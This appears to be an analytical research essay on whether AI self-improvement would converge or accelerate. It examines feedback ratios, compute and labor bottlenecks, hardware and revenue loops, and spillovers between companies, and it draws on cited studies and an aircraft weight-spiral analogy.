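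The comparison suggests that some of the agent's improvements made it better at improving itself. This feedback worked only through the agent's code, because the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. The improvements also carried over to a later model. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 percent. The run they reported took about two weeks, and they don't know whether the agent would have kept improving in a longer one.

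In *RSI-Env* (2026), one system changed both its scaffold and its model. It scored 82 percent at first on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, and reached 85 percent by rewriting its scaffold. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and retrained its model on them, which raised the score to 88 percent. Both gains were 3 percentage points, so the ratio of the second to the first is 1.

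That ratio is too uncertain to place the loop above or below any threshold. It would have been 2 if the middle score had been 84 percent, and 0.5 if it had been 86 percent. The ratio also depends on the scale used. The error rate fell from 18 to 15 to 12 percent, a cut of 17 percent in the first round and 20 percent in the second, and the ratio of those proportional cuts is about 1.2. The two rounds also involved different kinds of work, and a system that knows more facts isn't necessarily a better researcher. Cunningham and colleagues warn more generally that AI could improve quickly at optimizing research benchmarks without improving at every kind of work the loop needs.

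Srikanth and colleagues tested the feedback directly in what they call an "ignition test". They had the agent from step 47 propose rewrites and compared it with Weco's production agent, which had proposed the rewrites in the original run. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting code. The average final score was 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive.

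The final scores may be similar because the agents were equally good at proposing rewrites, or because both came close to the best score possible with that underlying model and those tasks. The original run, which ended at 0.778, fits either explanation. A harder set of tasks could help to distinguish them, but Srikanth and colleagues could not afford more runs of even the existing test.

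## Which conditions would make AI self-improvement converge?

An aircraft's weight spiral settles because the problem stays the same while the designer works through it. The feedback ratio stays below 1, the payload and range are fixed, and nobody invents a new kind of engine between rounds. The gains from AI self-improvement would settle in the same way if four conditions held:

- The gains per round shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.
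- The feedback ratio stays below 1 as AI becomes more capable.
- Outside inputs, such as researchers and computing hardware, stop growing.
- No new method reopens the room for improvement.

A constant ratio below 1 guarantees a finite total for the aircraft but not for AI, because companies also do research that doesn't depend on the feedback. As in Jones's equation, progress can slow without ever stopping, so a finite total requires a ceiling. A fixed ceiling is enough on its own, because a high ratio or extra researchers would only make AI reach it sooner. The other conditions determine whether the ceiling stays fixed and whether progress becomes very slow long before AI reaches it.

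### Burtsev's finite frontier

Burtsev represents the ceiling on capability, x, as a frontier X, the most that the current approach to research can achieve. In his main scenarios, the productivity of research falls with the square of the remaining room:

f(x) = (1 − x/X)²

The hardening rate is then σ = 2/(X − x). With X set at 1, it is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier and 20 at 0.9. The reproduction number is

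R = χa(X − x)/2

where a is the recursive gain and χ the fraction of it that gets through the development pipeline. Since χ can't exceed 1, R must be below 1 once the remaining room is less than 2/a. With a gain of 6, amplification ends when about a third of the room is left. With a gain of 15, it ends when about 13 percent is left.

Capability can still converge after an explosion. In the scenario with a gain of 15, R starts at 3.75 and peaks at about 5.3. AI goes from Burtsev's threshold for artificial general intelligence to his threshold for superintelligence in less than half a year, compared with 72 years without feedback. Capability approaches the same limit with or without feedback.

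A breakthrough can move the frontier. Suppose a is 3 and capability has reached 0.9, so R has fallen to 0.15. If a new method moves the frontier from 1 to 1.5, R rises to 0.9, but gains still fade. If it moves the frontier to 2, R rises to 1.65 and amplification starts again. Burtsev expects that AI could go through several such episodes, and warns against treating the limit of one research approach as a final ceiling.

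Physical limits on software are probably far away. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that training could become about a trillion times as efficient, with very wide uncertainty. A gain of about 100,000 times would let AI learn as efficiently as people do, and a further gain of about ten million times would still be possible. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take 25 years to reach that limit. If self-improvement levelled off sooner, something other than physical limits on software would have to be the cause.

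### Growth spurts

One possibility is that AI can improve only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary parts whose computing costs add up, so that overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each part:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only the second part. Suppose that the second part initially uses 90 units of compute and the first uses 10. Even if AI cut the 90 units to zero, the process could become only ten times as efficient.

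Growth could still speed up before self-improvement converges. The table assumes that AI reduces the resources needed for its part at a percentage rate proportional to overall efficiency.

| Cost of AI's part | Cost of the other part | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
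| 5 | 10 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

Efficiency grows fastest when the two parts make up equal shares of the total. After that, AI's share becomes too small to matter much. In the first four rows alone, the growth rate almost triples, even though the process can never become more than ten times as efficient. The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic could therefore come from a temporary speedup like this.

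Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less with designing new model architectures. The spurt of progress would resume if AI learned to improve architectures too, or if people kept improving them.

### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

Hardware for experiments is the most disputed bottleneck. If a company uses AI to get a hundred times as many researchers but adds no chips, the new researchers may just have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

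Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, labor can make up for a shortage of compute, but below 1, the shortage eventually limits total research effort. The table shows that effort when labor and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed.

| Increase in labor | Effort, elasticity 0.5 | Effort, elasticity 1 | Effort, elasticity 2 |
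|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labor can more than double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that growth could then explode only if research kept getting easier without any extra effort, a condition they find fairly implausible. At elasticities above 1, λ must exceed β for growth to explode, as in Jones's equation with full automation.

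Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite results from two ways of measuring compute. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, because the companies greatly increased their compute per employee as its price fell. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, it was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments. Models had grown so quickly that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper.

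The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but if it changed much over the years, both estimates could be wrong. They describe their results as similar across several checks, but in one check, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the first estimate from above 1 to 0.89.

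Whether self-improvement converges also depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale test. AI that extrapolated from small tests better than people do would ease the compute bottleneck without any new chips.

### Human work and the complexity brake

Work that only people can do creates a similar limit. In Tadepalli's model, suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited compute for them. Research output can then rise by at most a factor of

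(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − e))

where e measures how easily more output on one task can make up for less on another. If e is 0, AI that does half the tasks can at most double research, and AI that does 90 percent can make it ten times as productive. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limits are about 6 and 370.

This limit rises as AI learns more tasks. Tadepalli estimates from METR's time horizons that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the limit about 11-fold but makes AI labor only about 2.1 times as efficient. That is 3.45 doublings of the limit and 1.07 doublings of efficiency, and both figures must stay above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Both did in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability, and the model leaves out the need for experiments. But efficiency had the lower figure in 80 percent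 of the simulations, so a shortage of AI labor may slow self-improvement more than the tasks left to people.

Lambert's Interconnects essay puts more emphasis on human limits. He argues that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, but that few people can manage 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar ideas, and they are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that in post-training, the stages after a model has learned from its main body of text, over 90 percent of the challenge lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. A smaller obstacle is that executives still have to decide who gets the compute.

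*My picture of the present in AI* gives an example of how much such frictions can reduce a speed-up. It puts the speed-up at 1.6-fold for engineering but only 1.15- to 1.2-fold for overall AI progress. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress. On a logarithmic scale, between 30 and 40 percent of the engineering speed-up remains.

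Lambert links these frictions to the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. According to the summary Lambert quotes, patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. The decline is evidence of diminishing returns, but not of a finite total, because inventors kept adding new patents. In Burtsev's terms, the complexity brake is a positive hardening rate, and its effect depends on how strong the feedback is.

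One reader of Lambert's essay replied that new models would produce better training data, which would improve the next models and so cancel out the growing complexity. The reader didn't estimate the strength of this possible feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. To them, filtering pretraining text looks like a one-time gain. Data for later stages of training may be easier to keep producing, because AI can help build the practice tasks.

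Lambert expects linear progress, which would have no ceiling. METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. A single line can't explain that, but two lines with different slopes could, and nostalgebraist describes the company's progress as roughly linear both before and after the change.

### What if computing hardware stopped growing?

In most measurements of AI progress, algorithms and hardware improved together, so it is hard to tell how much algorithms would improve AI without better hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important algorithms work much better at large scale. It compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach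 a harder one. The paper estimates that, at 2023 compute budgets, the switch to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

On a logarithmic scale, that switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the 2012–2023 gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the 2023 figures are a long extrapolation.

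This result means that a discovery can keep producing measured progress for years after researchers make it. For example, a mixture-of-experts Transformer uses only part of the model on each piece of text. If a company trains the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute each year, the design's efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. If compute stopped growing, its efficiency relative to the LSTM would stop growing too.

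Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T stays fixed, capability stops at T², however good the algorithms become. This is a finite total of the kind the aircraft has, and a lack of new hardware causes it.

One reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because their companies were scaling up. If compute were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Another reply comes from Davidson (2026), who agrees in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale matters but expects it to be only a small drag. He guesses that companies compare their algorithms with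 those of a few months earlier, when they had almost as much compute. That comparison would leave out most of the growing benefit of older discoveries. Companies haven't published the data that would test his guess.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and that outside estimates have typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have used more.

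If training runs were smaller than outsiders thought, algorithms must have contributed more, and progress would be less likely to stall if training compute stopped growing. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The algorithms may have depended on a growing supply of hardware for experiments, which raises again the question that Whitfill and Wu couldn't answer.

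*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a closer link to hardware, with growth in AI's time horizon proportional to growth in compute. If compute grew more slowly, so would the time horizon. The model assumes that software alone can't drive an explosion, so it isn't evidence against one.

So far, hardware has kept growing. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute, so their compute can grow faster than chip production if they take a larger share. Once they have most of it, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. Local opposition could also slow growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to at least 20 American data center projects being canceled in the first three months of 2026.

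### Will new methods keep arriving?

The history of AI so far counts against the fourth condition. The Transformer arrived in 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the logarithmic gains in their reconstruction to it. Reasoning models followed in 2024, and they cite an estimate that switching to these models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Similarly, new engines and materials allowed airliners to improve again after decades of slow progress.

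People led the development of both methods. Lambert expects AI to become very good at refining existing methods, but doubts that it will find the next one. If he is right, AI would push each method toward its limit, and further progress would then depend on people discovering another. Progress would come in episodes, each of which might look like convergence near its end. If AI can find new methods itself, it can raise its own limit, whereas a lighter aircraft seat cannot.

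Large-scale methods may also be hard to discover with small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important new algorithm could look unimpressive, or even harmful, until someone tests it with a lot of compute. A halt in hardware growth could therefore make new breakthroughs less likely, as well as limiting the benefits of the most recent one.

### Money and chips

Hardware is an outside input only if AI doesn't help to pay for it or produce it. Cunningham and colleagues build on a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which gives a general way to combine several feedback loops. They identify three routes from a more capable AI model to the next one:

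- The model helps researchers find better algorithms.
- It earns money that pays for more training compute and data.
- It earns money that pays for more research compute, which leads to better algorithms.

Progress keeps accelerating if the strengths of the three routes add up to more than 1, assuming that the elasticities are constant and spending on hardware rises in line with revenue. The loop strength of 0.56 covers only the first route.

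A rough calculation shows how much the others could add. Let u be the percentage rise in revenue from 1 percent more effective compute. The second route then has a strength of u, if extra data makes no difference. If compute accounts for half of research effort and the return to research is 1, the third has a strength of u/2. The condition becomes

0.56 + 1.5u > 1

so u must be at least 0.29. Doubling effective compute would have to raise revenue by about 23 percent.

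Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues put revenue growth at about threefold a year. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, u would be ln 3/ln 10, or about 0.48, and the total would be about 1.28. A loop that converges with fixed hardware could therefore accelerate once its earnings pay for more hardware.

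This figure is probably too high. Revenue also grew because more people learned about AI products, and investors have paid for much of the spending. The calculation also assumes that companies can keep buying chips without pushing up their price. A company can't reinvest more than its customers can afford to spend, and Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI companies could "run out of GDP".

AI could also help design and manufacture the chips. Davidson and colleagues compare three loops. They assume that AI has automated all the work in each, and they set aside obstacles such as regulation. They describe their figures as very rough.

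| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for the software and chip technology loops together, and at 90 percent when chip production is included. The case for acceleration is strongest for chip production, because robots that could build everything needed for more robots and factories would double output each time their number doubled. Better chips also allow further software improvements suited to them. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient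 and then slows down, years before the hardware loops take over. Someone who measured the software loop during those years would conclude that AI self-improvement had converged.

Slow construction more often delays progress than stops it. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as general intelligence, and the available compute grows by about 28 percent a year. If companies have twice as much compute as they need when they reach general intelligence, waiting for hardware adds nearly four years to the 12 that software would take. With eight times as much as they need, hardware causes no extra delay.

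### Companies that learn from one another

Measurements at a single company could also miss a feedback loop that runs through several. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so a gain that stays inside either one fades. Now suppose each gain also produces 0.4 times as much improvement at the other company, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. A 1 percent gain at the first company then leads to 0.7 percent there and 0.4 percent at the second, or 1.1 percent in total. The next round adds 1.21 percent, so the gains grow even though each company's own reproduction number is below 1.

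For larger groups, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix and replaces R with the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which gains eventually grow each round. He simulated three situations with invented numbers.

| Situation | Research effort | Years to general intelligence | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
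| Global competition | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The transition to superintelligence is fastest under open exchange, even though research effort is lowest there and every laboratory starts below the threshold. Only the leading closed laboratory starts at the threshold.

Nobody has measured how much companies gain from one another's improvements. The redactions in METR's report suggest that Anthropic thinks it could be a lot. But companies often work on the same problems. If a company would soon have found a rival's improvement anyway, learning about it adds little, and the amount of copying overstates the gain.

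### How to test the conditions

Companies could test several of these conditions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute to find out whether labor can replace compute. The experiment would be cheaper with AI labor than with human labor. It would cost even less for a company to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

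Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its compute. The compute figures would help separate the effect of AI's work from the effect of extra hardware.

| Condition | Aircraft | Evidence for AI | Measurement that would test it |
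|---|---|---|---|
| Gains have a finite sum | Holds for any design that can carry its payload | Single components have clear limits, but the limits for software as a whole appear distant | Gains from successive models on tasks with plenty of room for improvement |
| Feedback ratio stays below 1 | Holds, and engineers can calculate the ratio | Probably below 1 on average since early 2025, but rising. Bottlenecks could lower it again | Research speed with new and old models, with the same staff and compute, and the cost of each further gain |
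| Outside inputs stop growing | Payload and range are fixed | Does not hold. Compute is still growing, and AI revenue helps to pay for it | Progress by teams with fixed compute, and algorithmic efficiency at several scales |
| No new method reopens the room | Holds within one design, but not between generations | Did not hold in 2017 or 2024 | The share of major new methods that AI finds, and how much room each one opens |
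| Gains from other companies don't push the ratio above 1 | Not applicable | Unknown | How much one company's discovery speeds up research at others |
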